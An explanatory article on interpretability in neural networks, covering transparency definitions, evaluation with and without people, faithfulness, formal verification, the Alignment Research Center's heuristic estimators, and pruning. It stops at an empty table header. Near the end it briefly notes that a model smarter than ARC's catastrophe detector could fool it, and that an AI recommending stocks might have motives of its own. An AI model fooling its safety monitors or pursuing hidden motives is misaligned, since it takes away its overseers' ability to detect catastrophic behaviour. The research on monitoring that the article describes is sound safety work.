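# Machine-readable and human-understandable interpretability in deep learning

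## Reading a network's numbers and understanding its decisions

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into its outputs. Much of it concerns neural networks, because nobody writes their rules by hand. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are correct but does not label what those numbers are for.

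Anyone who has the network's file can read every number in it, and a computer can use those numbers to recompute any output. Such a model is machine-legible, meaning a computer can inspect, simulate or check it, whether or not a person can follow. An explanation is human-understandable when it lets a person predict, check or correct what the model does. Any network is machine-legible with almost no extra effort, but human understanding takes work, and researchers disagree about how to tell when they have it.

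### A network small enough to follow

Suppose a network receives two numbers between 0 and 1: the average brightness of the left half of a photograph, x₁, and of the right half, x₂. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂

where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Here h₁ and h₂ are neurons, and the value a neuron takes for a particular input is its activation. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a deep network is a stack of many layers. Weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly one part of a network affects another. This network has six: x₁ enters h₁ with weight 1 and h₂ with weight −1, x₂ enters them with the signs reversed, and both neurons enter the output y with weight 1.

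For a photograph with brightness 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right, h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0 and the output is 0.7. Mirroring the photograph swaps the two neurons' values and leaves the output at 0.7. After trying a few more photographs, a reader sees that the network measures how unevenly lit a photograph is. That description is more useful to a person than the list of weights, because it lets them predict the output for photographs that nobody has run through the network.

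Real networks do the same arithmetic many more times. In the usual notation, the calculation is W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, all zero in the example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, gives this formula for one of the two main components of the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. The other component, attention, moves information between positions in a text. A large language model repeats both components over many layers, with billions of weights in all. Each multiplication is as easy as the ones above, but nobody can work through billions of them and arrive at an explanation such as uneven lighting.

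The neuron h₁ has a single function that a person can name. Real networks are harder to understand, partly because of their size. Also, as Barez and colleagues describe, a single neuron in a real network often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Someone who reads its activation still does not know which of those things caused it.

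### LeCun's claim and Kim's answer

According to Been Kim, Yann LeCun called deep learning models "already superinterpretable" because one can look at every node and see its numerical values. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was then directing AI research at Facebook. Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, recalled his remark in Quanta Magazine's 2019 interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. She answered that this suits computers, but people do not think that way. Someone describing a photograph would say that it shows a dog with really puffy hair, rather than list the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

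*now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports that LeCun argued in a debate at the 2017 NIPS conference that machine learning can do without interpretability. This account of his view is second-hand, and the post's writer knew of no recording.

The claim is right, but limited. Barez and colleagues similarly note that researchers can readily observe a network's internal states and intervene on them, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But nobody can inspect or interpret even a simple model without access to it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats access to a model, and the release of its parameters and code, as separate from whether anyone can analyse its mechanism.

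A small experiment in the forum post *Interpretability in ML* gives some support to Kim's side of the argument. The post trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, to recognise handwritten digits. Printed as a list, the weights are small decimals that a reader can't interpret. The post then arranges the same weights in the grid of the original image and colours them by value. The weights for "0" now show a ring with an empty centre, and the weights for "3" show the digit's curves. The rearrangement adds no information and would be of no use to a computer, but it gives a person most of the explanation.

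Names can also make a model seem easier to understand. Another forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can wet the sidewalk. The diagram looks clear, but if "sprinkler" and "rain" are replaced with random strings, the reader is lost even though the mathematics is unchanged. The post concludes that such models are no more interpretable than neural networks. A reply fairly objects that a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with five thousand, though a model with a trillion is no easier than one with a quadrillion. The photograph network supports both points. A reader who wasn't told what x₁ and x₂ stand for could still work out that it computes the distance between two numbers, but would have no idea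 that it had anything to do with light.

Kim was asking for less than complete understanding. In the same interview, she said she would rather cut down a tree with a chain saw she does not fully understand, given a manual on how to avoid cutting off her fingers, than spend five hours with a handsaw. Her later work suggests that even a partial translation may be hard. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have differing concepts, and argue that people will need new words for some of what networks represent. If they are right, some of a network's concepts have no existing human label like "puffy hair".

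### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "transparent" in at least three senses, which differ in what a person must understand about the model.

The strictest is simulatability. A model has it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The photograph network passes easily. (Researchers also apply the word to explanations, for how well a reader can predict the model's output from the explanation.)

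Decomposability instead requires each part of the model, down to the single input or parameter, to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a step in a medical model might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against taking such meanings at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

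Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but deep learning has no comparable guarantee. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

At the time, people commonly called linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, and a small one is about as clear as a model can be. Lipton objects that it is clear because it is small. What counts as a "reasonable time" for a person to work through a model is vague, but human capacity is limited enough that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, a deep tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree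 can also be enormous while any one prediction follows a short path through it, so a person may easily trace a single decision without understanding the whole tree.

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) demonstrated this difference with an audience exercise in their conference tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Listeners received an input (a kangaroo, in Australia, in sunny weather, and so on), followed a decision tree to its answer, and clapped or stomped accordingly. The first full example had three questions and the last about twenty. The presenters then asked whether anyone could explain the overall logic of the big tree or say which feature mattered most. This was a classroom exercise, not an experiment, but it separates the size of the tree from the readability of its questions, which were still in plain English in the big tree.

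### Testing with people and without them

If neither the type of model nor access to its numbers shows whether people understand it, somebody has to test whether they do. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in understandable terms "to a human", and sort the tests by who takes part and in what task.

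Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and check whether its explanations reduce errors. A good baseline is how much human-written explanations help. These studies are slow and expensive, but they give the strongest evidence.

Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Researchers might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. They might also give them an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output, which is called forward simulation, or ask what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Barez and colleagues score forward simulation as the probability that a person predicts the model's output correctly with the explanation,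 minus the probability without it. A score of zero means that the explanation did not improve people's predictions, however well written it is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers pick a formal quantity that stands in for understanding, such as the number of weights or the depth of a tree, and show that their method improves it. This costs little and turns interpretability into an ordinary optimisation problem. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept greater sparsity as evidence of interpretability only if earlier experiments have shown that this kind of sparsity helps people.

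Without those experiments a model can meet the proxy and leave its readers where they were. The digit experiments in *Interpretability in ML* include a neat case. The writer trained two decision trees of the same depth, three questions deep. One could ask only about properties with plain meanings, such as the width of the digit or the number of corners in its outline, and at the top it labelled anything narrower than 7.5 pixels a "1", which makes sense. The other could ask about the brightness of individual pixels, and its writer could not tell why training had picked the pixels it did. By depth the two trees are equally interpretable. (The obscure tree was also the better classifier, with 50 per cent accuracy against 33.)

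Depth measures only the number of questions, not their content. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, and point out that their form matters as well as their number. A specialist has chunks that an outsider lacks, and may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to "a smaller, more opaque one", a hypothesis they left for experiments to test. Even as a hypothesis, it shows that having fewer parts is a different goal from being easier to understand, and that a method can reduce the number of parts by packing more into each one.

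### Pruning, circuits and other terms

Pruning is the most direct way to give a network fewer parts. It removes weights or whole units from a trained network, usually with further training to recover accuracy. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, and the compression rate is the original number of weights divided by the number left. A network pruned from ten million weights to one million has a sparsity of 90 per cent and a compression rate of 10.

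Ablation means switching a part off, by fixing its activation at zero or at its average value, to see what changes. If h₂ is set to zero in the photograph network, photographs brighter on the left still get the right score, but those brighter on the right now score zero. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that suffices to reproduce one behaviour when the rest is off, so h₁ and its connections form a circuit for photographs brighter on the left. A circuit's nodes are the parts that researchers count, such as neurons or attention channels. Circuit size is an appealing measure of interpretability because nodes and connections can be counted. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use such a count as their main score in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but say that it is only a proxy. To find out whether a person could follow their circuits, they spent about a researcher-day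 on each of three.

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected the output. One common method calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Lipton cautions that the calculation holds only for inputs close to the original. In the photograph network, for example, extra light on the left raises the score if the left is already brighter, but lowers it if the right is brighter.

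A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another network's activations using a few features from a large learned set. Training rewards it for reconstructing the original activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike a polysemantic neuron, will represent one thing. People or other AI systems must still work out what each feature represents, typically from the inputs that activate it most.

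### Readable, understood, faithful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. It is separate from whether people can read the explanation or understand it. A complete printout of a network's weights is readable and completely faithful, but it doesn't help people understand the network's decisions. An explanation can also be clear and convincing but wrong about the model.

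Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a system that makes predictions and has a second component trained to explain them by imitating explanations people wrote. Its explanations will sound plausible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made its predictions. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

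Saliency maps can mislead in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, as *Interpretability in ML* summarises it, compared maps from a trained network with maps from a network whose weights were random. If a method produces much the same map for both, its maps reflect the input image rather than the model. Some popular methods failed this test, and an edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced images that looked similar to the real maps.

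Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation faithfully describes how a model decided, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users perform better does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. This problem limits even the strongest of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests. A study with doctors can show that an explanation is useful, but showing that it is true requires ablations or similar interventions on the network.

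The two aims can also conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls faithfulness the "non-negotiable scientific requirement" and legibility the human-facing one, and notes that pushing harder for sparsity can make features look cleaner but discard information that a faithful account needs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect some loss in every case, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and they ask researchers to report degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour being explained.

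## Explanations that a computer can check and a person need not follow

A computer can write down every step of any network's calculation on any input. For the photograph with brightness 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the record has three lines: 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so h₁ is 0.7; 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so h₂ is 0; 0.7 + 0 = 0.7, so the output is 0.7. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls such a record the "straightforward explanation". It is a formal proof that this input produces this output, since a program can check each line against the weights. The paper adds that it is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

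The same record for one word from a large language model would have billions of lines and would describe only what the model did with one text. To cover many inputs at once, a proof has to exploit some regularity in the network. People also look for regularities when they try to understand a network, so it is reasonable to ask whether better proofs are also better explanations.

### Proving a property for every input

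Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),  for x from 0 to 2

and suppose an engineer wants guaranteed limits on its output. The cheapest method tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so the difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but loose, because they combine values that never occur together. The first neuron reaches 2 only at x = 2, where the second is at 1, not 0.

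The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. From 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1. From 1 to 2, both neurons are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The verifier has to cancel x algebraically here, because tracking ranges would still give 0 to 2. Together, the two cases prove that the output stays between 0 and 1.

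A person who plotted the function would say that it rises to 1 and then stays there. This description is more useful to them than the proved limits because, unlike the limits, it lets them predict the output at 1.7.

Splitting can produce a very large number of cases. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the network follows a single linear formula only while the pattern of on and off neurons stays fixed. If n neurons in one layer all take the same single number as input, there are at most n switching points, which divide the range into at most n + 1 pieces. But if each of the n neurons has its own input, the neurons can switch independently, and all 2ⁿ patterns occur. Ten neurons then give 1,024 cases, and forty give more than a trillion.

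Verifiers try to rule out many cases together, but that doesn't always work. Bassan and Katz (2022) note in *Towards Formal XAI* that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In the usual query, they explain, the user supplies the network, a condition on its input, and a condition on its output. The verifier then either finds an input for which both conditions hold or proves that there is none. To show that f never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 2, the engineer asks the verifier for a counterexample, an x in that range with an output above 1.

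### Short explanations with a guarantee

A query of this kind checks one property that someone thought to ask about. Bassan and Katz use the same tools to explain individual decisions. Their explanation of a decision is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the network's label whatever values the other features take. The explanation is minimal if removing any one feature from the set breaks this guarantee.

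An explanation is minimal if none of its features can be dropped, but a smaller explanation may still exist. In one toy example, a network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and all three are 1. The first two inputs form a minimal explanation because fixing both determines the label and releasing either one can change it. But fixing the third input alone also determines the label. A search that drops features one at a time can stop at the pair and never find the single input.

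Their method starts with every feature fixed and releases them one by one, beginning with those that a quick approximate method ranks as least important. After each release, the verifier checks whether the label can change. If it can, the feature goes back into the explanation. Meanwhile, a second process looks for single pixels that can flip the label when altered. Every valid explanation must contain all of these pixels, so counting them (and, with more work, pairs of pixels) gives a lower bound on the size of any valid explanation.

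Bassan and Katz tested this on networks with 784 input pixels and 40 hidden neurons, trained to label handwritten digits or items of clothing. For each task they chose the 100 images the network was least confident about. After an hour per image, the explanations were on average at most 1.61 times the smallest possible size for digits, and 1.19 times for clothing. The digit explanations were also 9.7 per cent smaller than those from the best earlier verification method. Some searches ran out of time even though the networks were tiny by current standards.

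Grouping neighbouring pixels into "bundles" made the search much faster, and no search then hit the time limit. The resulting explanations covered more pixels, but Bassan and Katz found them "less complex and more comprehensible", an impression they formed from sample images and did not test with people. Such an explanation lets someone be certain that a patch of pixels guarantees the label "coat", but doesn't tell them what about the patch led the network to that label. Approximate methods were much faster, but very often returned sets of pixels that did not guarantee the label.

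### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, the algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works reduces the computation needed to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to try them all, and on average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent.

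The networks turned out to use a simple method. The attention component gives each number a share of attention that grows steeply with its size, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up. It then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually wins. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees, each yielding an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Three of them show the pattern:

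| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use most of the account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof saves work by having the computer check only certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them. In this design, a network that is right on those sequences must also be right on the more varied sequences that mix them. The third proof also relies on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

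A proof has to hold in the worst case, so Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts of the network whatever values would reduce accuracy most, rather than using ordinary ablation. This is why the guaranteed accuracy falls as the proofs get shorter. Understanding the network better can recover some of the lost guarantee. One algebraic trick, which works because some components barely vary, raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with roughly the same amount of computation.

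Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting how many free numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour once the proof's assumptions are granted. Trying every input leaves about a billion, the second proof about 16,000 and the shortest ones between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs thus tended to draw on more understanding. The guarantee was also tighter where the simplified account matched a network more closely, even among proofs of the same length. They call this evidence preliminary. The link between proof length and understanding is clear across the three rows of the table but much less so among the shortest proofs, which all take about the same amount of computation to check.

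If the pattern holds up, a computer could grade a human explanation by how much it shortens a proof, without asking anyone whether the explanation feels clear. But here people had worked out what the networks did before anyone wrote the proofs, and Gross and colleagues concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

Gross and colleagues also ran into a problem that would get worse in bigger networks. The table of numbers that controls attention is the product of several smaller tables, each of which is close to a much simpler one. Replacing each with its simple version introduces a small error, and a proof must allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice the errors don't combine that way, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues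 suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Arguments that settle for a best guess

That suggestion comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that also funded the project. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, place their proposal in a small table:

| | Understandable to people | Machine verifiable |
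|---|---|---|
| Certain | | Formal proof |
| Defeasible (a later argument can overturn it) | Interpretability | Heuristic argument |

The top left cell is empty in the original. The two-neuron function above would fit there, since "rises to 1, then stays" is easy to understand and can be proved in two cases. It is hard to think of a large network that would also fit.

The table follows from doubts about both established approaches. Christiano and colleagues are not sure that every model works in a way people can understand, or even what "understanding" would mean. They also see no reason to expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. A program has to be able to use a heuristic argument, but the argument need not give certainty and nobody has to follow it.

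Mathematicians already reason this way. Among whole numbers up to N, about one in ln N is prime. Nobody knows how to prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but treating the two events as unrelated gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs. Treating events as unrelated by default is called the presumption of independence. It can fail badly. It gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but one of those is always even, and accounting for that cuts the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3. For x and x + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent.

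The same thing happens inside a network. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2, and we want the variance of f(x), a measure of how much the output spreads around its average. The two neurons have variances of 1/3 and 5/48. If they were independent, the variance of their difference would be the sum, about 0.44. The true variance is about 0.10, because both neurons read x and their rises partly cancel. A heuristic argument here could consist of just their covariance, 1/6, which measures how far they rise together. Subtracting it twice from the sum gives the exact variance.

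Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no result until it has a complete proof, the estimator always gives an answer. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

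Nobody has yet found a general estimator that behaves sensibly. The 2022 paper lists six properties that such an estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but no program was known to have all six when it was published. The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but shows that one natural version of this requirement is computationally intractable for a fairly simple problem.

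### Estimating without running the network

By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had the more concrete goal of beating random sampling. The usual way to find out how often a network does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This works poorly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical alarm that goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The alarm goes off once in 10¹⁸ runs on average, so sampling would need about that many runs to detect it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three chances separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

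The post says that a person need not understand the explanation. It would be written in a formal language, could be as large as the network and might be "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". Only an algorithm would use it, to estimate the network's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center says that almost all other interpretability research aims to help people understand networks partially, whereas its own work aims for an algorithm to understand them fully.

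ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define formally. Suppose an estimator has only a rough argument that the average output is 0 as structural information, and it checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred cases but keep its guess of 0 for all the others, because it has no argument that their outputs should be similar.

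The summary of a talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC's version does not mention people, a striking change from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which requires an explanation to be understandable to a human.

The latest result is a partial success. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Its method uses the weights of a particular network to estimate the network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The summary consists of cumulants, starting with the averages, then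 the variances and covariances, then higher-order terms that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and, in wide networks, gives a better estimate.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. On a computing budget that would pay for 5,695 random samples, sampling is worse than useless for anything much rarer than one in 5,695, but Wu and colleagues were still within 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor extra steps take up most of the actual running time.)

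All these networks had random weights. They had learned nothing that needed explaining, so the explanation could be left empty, as the Alignment Research Center had noted. The result shows that a program can analyse weights more efficiently than it can test them, but it does not yet show that anyone can write the machine-readable explanation that a trained network would need. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees no longer apply once training has begun. They list trained networks as an open problem.

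The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch a network's training and record structure as it forms. One reason is that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview, says there is not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

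### What people still have to understand

The best argument for explanations that nobody reads is that networks may use concepts that people lack, as Hewitt and colleagues assume. An explanation in human terms would have to omit or distort such a concept, while a proof or an estimator could use it without anyone naming it. A language model could also read the explanation in a person's place, but somebody would then have to check the model's account.

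Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise well, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without this principle. They compare a model that makes predictions without giving reasons to a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them why. If an AI system recommends a stock, they say, an investor may want reasons about the business, especially if the system could have motives of its own.

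Whether a person needs to follow an explanation seems to depend on its purpose. An engineer who needs to know that an output stays between 0 and 1 can rely on a proof without reading it. But the proof is little help to someone who wants to correct the network, learn from it, or guess what it will do outside the range the proof covers.

A more immediate objection is the amount of computing required. The guarantees described here cover networks with 40 hidden neurons or a single attention layer. ARC expects that finding an explanation could take as much computing as training the network did. It considers this doubling a small burden if it avoids catastrophe, which is fair if the method works, but the method is not yet available to developers.

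Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can also be correct and still mislead, because someone may have chosen it for its effect. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, so that a first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is 1 raises the estimate to 1, even if the other two are both −1 and the true sum is −1. Christiano and colleagues show that a hostile selection of true facts can push some estimates arbitrarily far off, and that letting two opponents take turns choosing the facts does not reliably fix this. They respond that estimates are reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, but a person who can't follow an argument will have difficulty noticing cherry-picking.

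The 2025 version relies even more on trust. The Alignment Research Center does not require its estimator to be able to verify the explanation it receives, reasoning that a sound procedure for producing explanations during training would already ensure accuracy. The heading in the 2022 table, "machine verifiable", is therefore too strong for this version, because the computer can use the explanation but people have to trust the process that produced it.

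Finally, a person has to choose and understand the property being checked. A verifier needs its conditions as formulas. "The output stays between 0 and 1" is easy to express this way, but nobody can write "the photograph shows a dog" as a formula about pixels. For dangerous behaviour, the Alignment Research Center proposes a detector, built from other AI systems, that labels each output as catastrophic or not, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The later overview calls the question of what to align a model to the "most neglected part of ARC's agenda". Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector will flag an output is useful only if the detector recognises catastrophes, and a person has to judge whether it does.

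## What pruning removes and why a smaller network can stay obscure

Engineers prune networks mainly to save memory, energy and time. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Tran and colleagues wanted to run large image classifiers on phones, where fetching a weight from main memory takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying by it. Removing weights helps with this even if nobody can understand the network that remains. People only later began to hope that pruning would also make networks easier to understand.

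### Score, remove, retrain, repeat

In magnitude pruning, Han and colleagues train a network as usual, delete every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold, and then train the remaining weights further to compensate for the deleted ones. Without this retraining, the image classifier AlexNet kept its accuracy only down to about half its weights. Retraining allowed it to keep its accuracy with a fifth of its weights after one round of pruning, and with a ninth after several rounds. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

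When each round removes the same fraction r of the remaining weights, as in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), n rounds leave (1 − r)ⁿ of the original weights. Eight rounds at 20 per cent leave 0.8⁸, or 16.8 per cent.

Pruning gradually helps because magnitude pruning scores each weight on its own. Suppose a neuron receives the same signal through two weights, 0.3 and 0.4, and either could carry it alone after retraining. A threshold of 0.5 deletes both at once, and the signal is lost. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that magnitude pruning can remove weights that would have become important once others were gone.

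Magnitude also ignores the strength of the signal that a weight multiplies. This matters in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore introduced a score called Wanda:

score = |weight| × ‖input‖

where ‖input‖ is the square root of the input's summed squares over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 1 scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight and Wanda removes the second. Wanda compares a weight only with the others entering the same neuron, and removes the same share from each neuron.

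Wanda needs no retraining. When it removed half the weights of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the model's average score on seven language tasks fell from 60.0 to 54.2 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent after magnitude pruning. The 65-billion-weight version's score fell only from 67.0 to 66.7 per cent with Wanda.

### Single weights or whole filters

Many image networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and the next layer takes these maps as input. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) rank filters by the sum of their absolute weights and delete the lowest-ranked. They also delete the maps those filters produced and the next layer's weights that applied to those maps, and then retrain the network. On a classifier of small photographs, this removed 64 per cent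 of the weights, and the error rate fell from 6.75 to 6.60 per cent.

One reason to prune whole filters rather than single weights is speed. Pruning single weights leaves zeros scattered through the network's weight tables, and ordinary software gains little speed from them. Deleting a filter makes the tables smaller, so there is less to compute.

Deleting a filter gives a human reader one thing fewer to interpret, but deleting a single weight usually leaves the neurons at both ends in place. Han and colleagues remove a neuron only once it has no inputs or no outputs left. Before pruning, the first layer of their digit classifier has 300 neurons, each connected to 784 pixels, and pruning keeps 8 per cent of the layer's weights. If all 300 neurons remain, each still combines about 63 pixels on average.

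### Lottery tickets

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) changed the retraining step. They trained a network from random weights, pruned the smallest weights, and reset each remaining weight to its initial value. Then they trained the reduced network, often repeating the cycle over many rounds. They found reduced networks with 10 to 20 per cent of the original weights, or fewer, that matched the full network's accuracy in no more training time. They call these networks winning tickets because the remaining weights happened to start with values that suited training.

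Winning tickets lost their advantage when the same connections were given new random starting values. With 21 per cent of the weights remaining, a digit classifier with its original starting values reached its best point 2.5 times faster than one with new values, and was half a percentage point more accurate. A diagram of the surviving connections therefore can't explain by itself why a winning ticket works.

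Resetting the weights also means that an explanation of the pruned network may not be faithful to the original. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, chose this procedure because it gives the smaller network a chance to learn different functions, so the pruned network may not work the way the original did.

### Why fewer parts might help

One of three hypotheses that Frankle and Bau set out to test is the optimistic view that unnecessary weights only obscure a simpler function. This would be true if we added a third neuron, ReLU(0.02x₁ + 0.01x₂), to the earlier photograph network, which measures uneven lighting with six weights. If the neuron entered the output with weight 0.03, it could change the output by at most 0.0009, but a reader would have to work that out before ignoring it. Pruning the three smallest weights would restore the original network, which a person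 could follow.

Han and colleagues' digit classifier is a modest real example. After pruning, most of the surviving first-layer weights connect to pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits appear. A picture of these weights shows this at a glance.

But superfluous weights can be large. Suppose the photograph network instead gains two identical neurons, each computing ReLU(x₁), which enter the output with weights 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel exactly. Magnitude pruning and Wanda both score one weight at a time, so they would keep the 5 and the −5 until last, even though removing both neurons would simplify the network without changing its output.

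The optimistic view also draws on the broader idea that "to understand is to compress". *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that more and more computer scientists believe this. It cites the deep learning researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that a network which compresses its training text very well must have extracted the rules behind it. His argument is about what the network learns from data, and it doesn't follow that a person who receives the compressed network learns those rules too.

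### How much is left to read

ResNet-50, the image classifier that Frankle and Bau pruned, has about 25.6 million weights. It keeps its full accuracy when pruned to 16.8 per cent of them, about 4.3 million. Reading those at one weight per second would take 149 eight-hour days. The table gives the same calculation for other pruned networks.

| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Time to read at one per second |
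|---|---|---|---|
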